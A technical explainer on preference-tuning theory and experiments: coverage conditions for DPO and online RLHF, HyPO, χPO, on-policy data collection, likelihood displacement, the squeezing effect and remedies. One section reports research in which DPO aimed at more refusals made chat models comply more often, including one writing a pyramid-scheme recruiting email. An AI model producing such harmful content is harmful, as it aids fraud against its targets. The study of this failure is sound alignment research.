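In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked out what DPO and online RLHF each need from a dataset. In their analysis, both methods start from the same preference pairs, sampled from the reference model, and aim to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if

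$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$. If the policies include one that always gives the response $y$, the reference model must give $y$ a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local KL-ball coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$. It is the weaker condition, and $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$. Both constants depend on the single worst response, unlike the coverage profile, which measures how common such responses are.

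The constants matter because the learner can fit rewards only to responses in the data. If the tuned model writes a response $C$ times as often as the reference model, an error in that response's estimated reward counts $C$ times as much.

Let $e$ be the mean squared error of the reward estimates on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the estimate is the policy's implied reward. Song and colleagues proved in their Theorem 4.1 that global coverage is enough to bound DPO's shortfall in $J$ by order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e}$. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the shortfall of online RLHF by order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{e}$, where $\varepsilon=2R'/\beta$ and the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$.

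This value of $\varepsilon$ follows because the RLHF policy does at least as well on its own objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. The policy's average score can exceed the reference model's by at most $2R'$, so its penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, is also at most $2R'$. With scores between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL divergence is at most 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

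### Two policies with the same DPO loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities of about 0.5 each, and $y_3$ a probability of one in a million. The dataset contains only comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$. The table compares two possible results of training. It gives the loss at $\beta=0.1$ for a pair in which the rater preferred $y_1$.

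| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Modest policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Runaway policy | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.63 | 13.4 |

Both policies make $y_1$ four times as likely as $y_2$, and the loss depends only on this ratio. The modest policy is a small improvement on the reference model, but the runaway policy nearly always gives a response that no rater has judged.

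A moderate error in the implied reward can produce the runaway policy, because a small $\beta$ turns ordinary differences in reward into very large differences in probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy's implied reward for $y_3$ is only 1.7 higher than for $y_1$, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means a rater would choose $y_3$ over $y_1$ about 85% of the time.

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, which would strongly favour the modest policy unless $y_3$ really had a much higher reward. But DPO is only guaranteed to give the same result as optimising that objective directly if the implied reward is correct for every response, including those absent from the data. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out that the usual argument for DPO relies on coverage assumptions that nobody had formalised.

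Song and colleagues proved an extreme version of this failure in their Proposition 4.1. When global coverage fails, a policy can have an accurate implied reward on the reference model's responses and still have $J=-\infty$. Their proof also uses three responses, but the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. The implied rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by $\sqrt{e}$, which multiplies the probability of each by $\exp(-\sqrt{e}/\beta)$. The remaining probability goes to $y_3$. If $\sqrt{e}=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, then $y_3$ receives 9.5%. Any positive probability on a response that the reference model never gives makes the KL divergence infinite, so $J=-\infty$.

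### What sampling from the current model adds

The KL divergence in the objective is an average over responses from the model being trained, so estimating it directly requires samples from that model. If training began to drift towards the runaway policy, $y_3$ would appear among those samples, and each appearance would add a large penalty. Once $y_3$ reached a probability of 0.975, nearly every sample would have a log-ratio of 13.8. DPO never draws these samples, so its loss would stay at 0.63 throughout.

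This check requires neither new human judgements nor a reward model. Song and colleagues used it to build Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on pairs from the fixed dataset, samples new responses from the current model, and uses these unlabelled responses to estimate and penalise the KL divergence.

They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, with two sizes of the Pythia language model. Each run passed through the preference data once, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table gives averages over three runs.

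| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model at both sizes, although the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 percentage points between runs. Both methods used the same preference labels, so better labels can't explain the improvement. Some of it may have come from staying closer to the reference model, which a larger $\beta$ in DPO would also encourage. HyPO still had lower win rates than PPO in comparable work, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain every advantage of online RLHF. Some controlled experiments also cast doubt on whether coverage explains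 the gap at all.

The KL figures are evidence against the claim that tuning moves the model little. After a single pass through the data, the smaller DPO model had a KL divergence of 44.9 nats from the reference model, on summaries at most 53 tokens long. This means that the DPO model gave its own summaries, on geometric average, about $3\times10^{19}$ times the probability that the reference model did.

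### When no probability is exactly zero

A softmax never gives a response a probability of zero, so Proposition 4.1 doesn't strictly apply to a real language model. The loss is finite even if $y_3$ has a probability of one in a million. If the modest policy is the best one, a policy that moves 9.5% of its probability to $y_3$ has a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats, and the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is only 0.12.

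Global coverage now holds too, so Theorem 4.1 provides a guarantee for DPO, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ is a million in this example. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_3$ have the same true reward, and the reward of $y_2$ is lower by just enough to make the modest policy optimal. Up to a constant shift, which doesn't affect preferences, the runaway policy's implied rewards are then correct for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 1.7 too high for $y_3$. Because the reference model almost never gives $y_3$, the mean squared error is only about $3\times10^{-6}$. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem bounds the shortfall in $J$ at about 1,700. The actual shortfall is 1.3, nearly all of it from the KL penalty.

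The guarantee is even weaker for responses of realistic length. A model's own 200-token response can easily have a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$, so a bound that covers every policy needs a constant of at least $2\times10^{19}$. The mean squared error of the implied reward would have to be below about $10^{-39}$ for the theorem to guarantee a shortfall of less than 1.

RLHF has a similar problem. Song and colleagues note that the local constant $C_\varepsilon$ is always finite but can grow exponentially, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still give far too much probability to a response that is very unlikely under the reference model. For example, putting 10% of the policy's probability on a response to which the reference model gives $2\times10^{-23}$ would add only 5 nats to the divergence. The runaway policy, at 13.4 nats, is well within the 20-nat limit for RLHF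 when scores lie between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta=0.1$. It would be the optimal RLHF policy if the reward model overrated $y_3$ by 1.7.

The theoretical gap between DPO and RLHF is therefore narrower for real models than the contrast between an infinite and a finite loss suggests. Both methods rely on a guess about how good $y_3$ is. DPO computes nothing about $y_3$ during training, whereas in RLHF the guess is an explicit score that developers can inspect, clip or correct. Sampling in RLHF also shows developers the response if it becomes common.

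### Whether shared features rule out the bad solution

Training may not find the runaway policy, even though that policy fits the data. A network can't adjust the probability of each response independently, and this restriction may exclude most of the bad solutions.

Song and colleagues illustrate this by describing each response with two numerical features: $(1,0)$ for $y_1$, $(0,1)$ for $y_3$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $y_2$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, then

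$$r(y_3)=2r(y_2)-r(y_1),$$

so comparing $y_1$ with $y_2$ also reveals the value of $y_3$. If the three responses in the earlier example had these features, a preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ would imply that $y_3$ was even worse, and the probability of $y_3$ would fall to about one in ten million. In this setting, the data only need enough variety to determine the weight of each feature, and they can do that without containing every response.

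The same researchers simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and generated comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among those 50. This is a theoretical analogue of the hope that pretrained features let a model apply what it learns from other writers' text to its own.

Training may avoid the runaway policy even without shared features. If every response had its own independent score in the softmax, plain gradient descent on the DPO loss would raise the score of $y_1$, lower the score of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave the score of $y_3$ unchanged. Training that starts from the reference model would then reach the modest policy. However, when Song and colleagues simulated 500 unrelated responses with comparisons among only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the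 unseen half. This doesn't follow from the gradient argument, so the choice of optimiser or the policy's parametrisation must matter.

A real network falls between these cases. Each update changes weights that also affect many responses outside the data, and the effect can be good or bad. If raters preferred $y_1$ for its frankness but it was also longer, the network may learn to favour length, and the most probable response after training could be long and bad.

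Early stopping offers some further protection. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as limiting which policies training can reach, since stopping gradient descent early roughly limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. This gives some theoretical support to the claim that tuning moves the model little. But a small change in weights can still cause a large change in the probabilities of whole responses, as the KL divergences on TL;DR show.

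### Pessimism and a different link function

Shared structure can also lead DPO to the wrong answer with high confidence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four responses. In one instance, the reference model gives a safe response a probability of 0.5, two rare responses 0.005 each, and a useless response the remaining 0.49. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the useless one 0. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which.

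About 13% of datasets with 100 pairs contain neither rare response, and the learner can't tell from them which one is good. If it guesses wrong, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives the bad rare response a probability of about 60%. The average true reward falls from 0.26 under the reference model to 0.20, even though the data contain plenty of evidence that the safe response is worth 0.5. A larger $\beta$ would prevent this but keep the model too close to the reference model's mediocre mixture. Huang and colleagues used a more elaborate example to prove that sometimes no value of $\beta$ solves both problems. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, a common remedy, also fails in their example.

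Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have a standard answer, which they call pessimism: when the data leave a response's value uncertain, assume that it is low. The difficulty is measuring the uncertainty in a large network. Huang and colleagues avoid measuring it directly by penalising departures from the reference model more heavily. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Writing $z$ for the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, it replaces

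$$\log z\qquad\text{with}\qquad z+\log z.$$

The method also clips the difference between the two terms in the loss. The extra $z$ comes from the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of the ratio. The KL divergence instead uses the average of the ratio's logarithm, which stays small even when the ratio is huge. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, $\log z$ rises from 0 to 6.9, while $z+\log z$ rises from 1 to about 1,007.

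A given reward advantage can therefore raise a response's probability far less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal KL-penalised policy can make a response up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was. Under the new penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor. In the four-response example, χPO has the same error about the rare responses, but it gives the bad one a probability of only about 3% and the safe one about 93%. The average true reward rises to 0.47.

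The advantage also appears in how much the dataset has to cover. Huang and colleagues measure the coverage of a policy by

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

In the earlier three-response example, the coverage coefficient is 1.36 for the modest policy and about 950,000 for the runaway one. The amount of data χPO needs to match a policy is proportional to the coefficient of that policy alone, so χPO could learn to do as well as the modest policy without data on $y_3$. The amount DPO needs depends roughly on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent, whether or not that policy performs well.

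The proof assumes a limit on how much the implied reward can differ between any two responses, for every policy the network can represent. Under DPO's logarithm, such a limit excludes very few policies. The implied rewards of the runaway policy span only 1.8 when $\beta=0.1$. With the new function they would span about 97,500, so any sensible limit would exclude that policy. However, the χPO loss, like the DPO loss, contains only responses from the dataset, and clipping it doesn't directly enforce the limit on other responses.

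Huang and colleagues tested χPO and DPO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. With standard settings, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one pass through the data, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, which is not a meaningful difference. After four passes they were 48.0% and 38.0%. With $\beta$ reduced to 0.005, DPO won only 14.7% of comparisons after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. Short training with a reasonably strong penalty seems to have avoided most of the damage in this task, so the theory is a better guide to what happens when developers train for longer or with a weaker penalty.

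### How coverage improves round by round

Pessimism is a way to learn as well as possible from a fixed dataset. The alternative is to collect new data as the model changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026) analyses a simple version in which, each round, the current model writes pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO updates the model on the new batch.

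The first batch comes from the starting model and may cover the target policy poorly. If the batch is large enough, the update still moves the model closer to the target. The improved model then produces more of the responses that the target policy favors, so the next batch of the same size is more informative and leads to a more accurate update. The central theorem is that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

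The comparison with offline learning uses a number $C$ for how badly the starting model and others within a set distance of the target could cover it. To bring the error in the model's parameters down to $\varepsilon$, an offline learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled pairs. This is a lower bound for the worst case, and it applies to any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting model, so no cleverer loss function could get around it. On-policy DPO needs at most on the order of

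$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

pairs, where $R$ now limits the size of the parameters. The offline learner pays the cost of poor coverage again for every increase in precision, while the on-policy learner pays it only in a logarithmic number of rounds. If $C=20{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give 2 million pairs offline and about 92,000 on-policy, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

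Even with on-policy sampling, both learners need about $C$ pairs before they can make reliable progress, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$.

The theorem also assumes that the policy depends linearly on a fixed set of features and that the annotator's labels follow the true preferences. The second assumption matters more for safety, because a model trained with a mistaken annotator converges on that annotator's preferences. It also means that each round adds information about which responses are good, whereas HyPO uses new responses only to measure how far the model has moved.

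In a test on TL;DR, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained only on the first round's data peaked early and then got worse. The starting model had written all the responses in that fixed dataset, so the difference came from refreshing the data.

The lower bound doesn't show that all off-policy data is inadequate. If the pairs come from another source, such as a different language model, the result depends on that source's coverage, which may be better or worse than the starting model's. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also proposes a hybrid method that draws half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution. Developers can compute this distribution before training so that it covers every direction in the feature space. In the linear setting, the method removes the dependence on the starting model's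 coverage and reaches the target accuracy in two rounds. The proof shows that well-chosen off-policy data can provide coverage that the model's own samples lack, although a real language model has no short list of known features from which to compute such a distribution.

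## How preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer

DPO is meant to make preferred responses more likely, but it often makes them less likely even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and define it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset.

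The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the preferred response loses goes to others. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Why both responses can fall

The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred response has gained relative to the dispreferred one. Suppose both start with a probability of 20%. The table compares two possible results of training with $\beta=0.1$.

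| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| Preferred doubles, dispreferred halves | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.626 |
| Preferred halves, dispreferred falls to an eighth | 10% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 0.626 |

Either way, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's increases by a factor of 4, so the loss is the same. But in the last row, the model gives a response from outside the pair seven times out of eight.

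That explains why the loss can be low after displacement, but not why training would get there. The cause is that responses in a real network share weights. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)$, which are the directions in weight space that raise each response fastest. A small step on one pair moves the weights along $g^+-g^-$, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

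$$g^+\cdot(g^+-g^-)=\|g^+\|^2-g^+\cdot g^-.$$

The squared length of the preferred response's gradient measures how much training on that response raises its own probability. The inner product with the rejected response's gradient measures how much pushing down the rejected response also lowers the preferred one, since the two depend on many of the same weights. If the inner product is larger than the squared length, the preferred response becomes less likely.

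For example, let $g^+=(1,1)$ and $g^-=(2,1.5)$. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by $2-3.5=-1.5$, and that of the dispreferred response by $3.5-6.25=-2.75$. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.25, so the loss decreases.

The preferred response's probability can fall in this way only if $g^-$ is longer than $g^+$. Gradients tend to be longer for responses with more tokens, and for responses with tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Off-policy data could therefore make displacement worse, since a rejected answer by another writer is likely to contain low-probability tokens. But a preferred answer by another writer also has a longer gradient, which helps counter displacement.

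### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token such as Yes, No or Never. After brief SFT on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens and excluded runs in which the loss rose at any point. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the remaining runs.

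| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

Tajwar and colleagues attributed displacement to limited model capacity and many training examples. These factors can't fully explain it if it also happens when a model with 8 billion parameters trains on a single pair of words.

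But the shift to the opposite meaning was mostly brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps, but by step 25 it was no longer among the top gainers, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. In the Gemma-2B runs and the "Sure" runs of Llama-3-8B, the preferred token ended training with a much higher probability than it started with. Most of the lasting displacement was benign because it was between different spellings of the same word.

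The way a model scores tokens explains how "Yes" can gain at all. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has a list of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$, and the token's score is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. Training on one pair of tokens moves $h$ along $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. Apart from a constant that is the same for all of them, the log-probability of every other token then changes in proportion to

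$$W_z\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}).$$

Suppose the unembeddings had just two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is, with No at $(2,1)$, Never at $(3,0)$ and Yes at $(-2,1)$. Subtracting Never from No gives $(-1,1)$, or "less negative and plainer". Adding this difference to $h$ changes the score of Yes by $+3$, of No by $-1$ and of Never by $-3$. Training has raised No relative to Never, but Yes has gained the most.

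Real unembeddings have far more dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in them. In all six cases they measured, the difference vector had a larger component at right angles to the preferred token's unembedding than along it, so much of the push was not toward the preferred token.

### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum over the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score of a pair is

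$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2.$$

This score is the earlier condition on gradients with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Developers can compute it before training with one pass over the dataset. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. It also replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with 1.

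To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by many language models. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model they tried, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the group with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings, didn't predict displacement.

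The score partly reflects length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long dispreferred response adds many positive terms to the score. Consistent with this, many of the highest-scoring pairs had a dispreferred response longer than the preferred one. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for length.

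The score also treats each pair in isolation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares updates on single pairs with updates on many pairs at once. It reports that training on one pair also raises the probability of responses with a similar meaning, and that updates from related pairs interfere with each other. Such interference could lower the probability of a preferred response even if its own pair has a low score.

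### Training to refuse that made models comply

The most worrying result for safety comes from Razin and colleagues' attempt to make two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse more often. They trained on about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They then ran one pass of DPO with $\beta=0.1$.

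Both models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had twice declined, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO on such pairs.

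No part of the training rewarded helpfulness at the expense of refusal, so the drop in refusal rates wasn't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Choosing at random between responses of the same type led to a similar outcome, so the tie-breaking method doesn't explain the drop either. Refusal rates fell after training only on pairs of two refusals and also after training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

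Razin and colleagues tried three changes:

- They added an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response.
- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, most of which consisted of one refusal and one non-refusal.
- They replaced the models' own responses with "gold" responses from SORRY-Bench, which a diverse set of other models had written and people had labelled.

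The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| With an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Filtered by CHES score | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates by more, even though the preferred responses still became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Safety therefore depends on where the probability goes, which the log-probability of the preferred responses doesn't measure. Filtering also left only about 18 pairs and therefore fewer updates, which could explain a smaller fall in refusals but not a rise.

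The harmful pairs in this experiment were on-policy, since each model had written both responses itself, and broad pretraining still didn't prevent the damage. The off-policy gold pairs caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on pretraining as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that off-policy data causes the damage.

It also doesn't show that off-policy data is safer. Every gold pair contained a refusal and a non-refusal, while most of the models' own pairs didn't. Razin and colleagues also used a learning rate five times lower for the gold pairs because higher rates were unstable. Either difference could explain the better result. A fair comparison would use gold pairs with the same share of pairs in which both responses are refusals, and the same learning rate.

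The models' own pairs also stayed fixed while the models changed. If the researchers had collected new responses during training, compliant answers would have appeared increasingly often, and the new pairs would have ranked them below refusals. This might have stopped the decline. The experiment rules out another writer's text as the cause of the failure, but stale data may still have contributed.

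### The squeezing effect

Off-policy pairs may cause trouble for a separate reason. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that when training pushes down an already improbable response, most of the displaced probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They called this the squeezing effect.

This follows from the softmax. A small step that lowers the log-probability of one token raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the score of the most likely of them rises most. The table shows the effect of a single step of size 1 on a choice among four tokens.

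| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.0% | 43.8% |
| B | 30% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| C | 9.9% | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Pushing down D's probability frees less than 0.1 percentage points, yet A gains 8 points, nearly all of them from B and C. No rater disliked B, but it becomes less likely even if it was a good answer. Pushing down A's probability instead makes B, C and D all more likely.

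A rejected response that the model sampled itself usually consists of tokens like A or B, while one from another writer is more likely to contain tokens like D. Ren and Sutherland also show that squeezing is stronger when the model's probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Pretraining typically produces this concentration, so it contributes to the problem.

DPO complicates this because it pushes the preferred response up as well as pushing the rejected one down. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same, so both pushes act on the same set of scores, and their side effects on every other candidate token cancel exactly. After that point, the preceding texts differ and the side effects cancel only partly.

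DPO pushes less hard on a pair once the model separates the two responses well, but with $\beta=0.1$ the push weakens slowly. It falls to a tenth of its initial strength only when the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by about 29 nats relative to that of the dispreferred one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which examines models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", meaning rejected answers that are already implausible. The downward push on these answers is still too strong, even though the loss on such a pair is small.

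To see where the probability goes in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 off-policy pairs. They tracked many kinds of response, including rephrasings of both answers, answers to other questions and random sentences, and all of these became less likely during DPO. They also recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen during SFT.

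A model whose probability is this concentrated tends to repeat phrases. But developers normally use far fewer than eight passes for DPO, and these models are small, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary training.

Oddly, the theory suggests running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so lowering their probability during DPO does less unintended damage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as a way to make the rejected responses more on-policy. Ren and Sutherland compared the resulting model with one that had ordinary SFT. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the modified model's answers only 47% of the time, as expected after training on bad answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them 69% of the time and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time.

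This is good evidence that improbable rejected responses do harm, since both models trained on the same pairs with the same DPO settings. It also suggests that a response's effect depends on its probability under the model just before DPO, not on who wrote it.

### Changing the source of each response

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately. They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. For the on-policy responses, the 33B model wrote eight solutions per problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy dispreferred ones came from a weaker model, Qwen-7B.

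The table shows the change in log-probability per token for the 33B model and the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, that percentage was 44.5% for the 33B model and 32.2% for the 13B model.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Full marks, 33B | Full marks, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | On-policy | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% | 37.1% |
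| Off-policy | On-policy | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% | 32.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% | 28.3% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% | 26.8% |

The preferred responses became less likely only when the model had written both the preferred and the rejected responses, and that training produced the best scores. Off-policy preferred solutions became clearly more likely, but this didn't reliably improve the model's answers. A developer who judged these runs by the probability of the preferred responses would not have picked the one with the best scores.

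Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy pairs to a slower fall in the probability of the dispreferred responses. They point out that the loss becomes more sensitive to this probability as it approaches zero. But their appendix shows that the gradients on individual token logits stay similar in size for both responses. In the 33B results, the probability of the dispreferred responses fell by almost the same amount in the two settings with off-policy preferred responses, yet the scores differed by more than 2 percentage points.

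The clearest losses are in the 13B model, whose score fell below its starting point whenever the dispreferred responses came from Qwen-7B, which fits the squeezing effect. But all of the 13B model's training data came from other models. Even its "on-policy" responses came from a larger model in the same family, because Yan and colleagues considered the two models' outputs similar enough. The sources also differ in quality and style as well as familiarity, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of probability.

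### When the probability goes somewhere better

Displacement can also be what a developer wants. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good model should give neither. Song and colleagues, whose coverage theorems explain when DPO can learn from limited data, illustrate this in their Example 6.1. The example has the same three responses, each with two features, used earlier to show how shared features can help. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and raters compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$.

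Let the rewards be 1 for $y_1$, 5.5 for $y_2$ and 10 for $y_3$. (The printed reward weights would make $y_1$ the best response, so they appear to be in the wrong order.) Raters will nearly always prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$. Because the features are linear, training DPO on this preference raises $y_2$ relative to $y_1$ and raises $y_3$ even more. With $\beta=1$, the probability of $y_2$ falls from 33% to about 1%, and that of $y_3$ rises to about 99%. This meets the definition of likelihood displacement, but the probability moves to the best response, even though there was no data on it. The preferred responses also became less likely on average in the paper's larger simulation with shared features.

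The same process made "Yes" more likely when the model was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". In both cases, training moves the model from the dispreferred response towards the preferred one and then past it, which raises the probability of responses further in that direction. This helps if those responses are better still. Training on a preference for a correct proof over a flawed one may well lead to better proofs, but a preference for a polite refusal over a blunt one could lead to compliance. That can't fully explain the SORRY-Bench result, because refusals also fell when the researchers broke ties at random and the pairs had no consistent direction.

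Pushing down bad answers may also have benefits that SFT lacks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of the DPO update and tracks their effects during training. The downward part initially hurts performance on unfamiliar tasks but later helps. The paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. A remedy that removed the downward push might therefore lose this benefit.

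### Remedies

Several remedies weaken the downward push without removing it. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the dispreferred term in the loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. With $f=0.5$, the two outcomes at the start of this section no longer have the same loss. The loss is about 0.64 if the preferred response's probability doubles and the dispreferred one's halves, but about 0.68 if both fall.

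Yang and colleagues proved that, for a single update, DPO-Shift's gain over ordinary DPO in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to $1-f$ times a weighted average of $g^+\cdot g^-$, the inner product behind the side effect that causes displacement. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so DPO-Shift should usually help. It also narrows the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. In their tests, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B did better with DPO-Shift than with DPO on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades.

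Yan and colleagues made a similar change, Flex-DPO, which uses a separate $\beta$ for each response. With $\beta$ set to 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the dispreferred one, the 33B model's share of full marks rose slightly, from 29.9% to 30.1% on one mathematics test and from 80.2% to 81.2% on another. On poem writing, lowering the dispreferred response's $\beta$ below about 0.08 made results worse.

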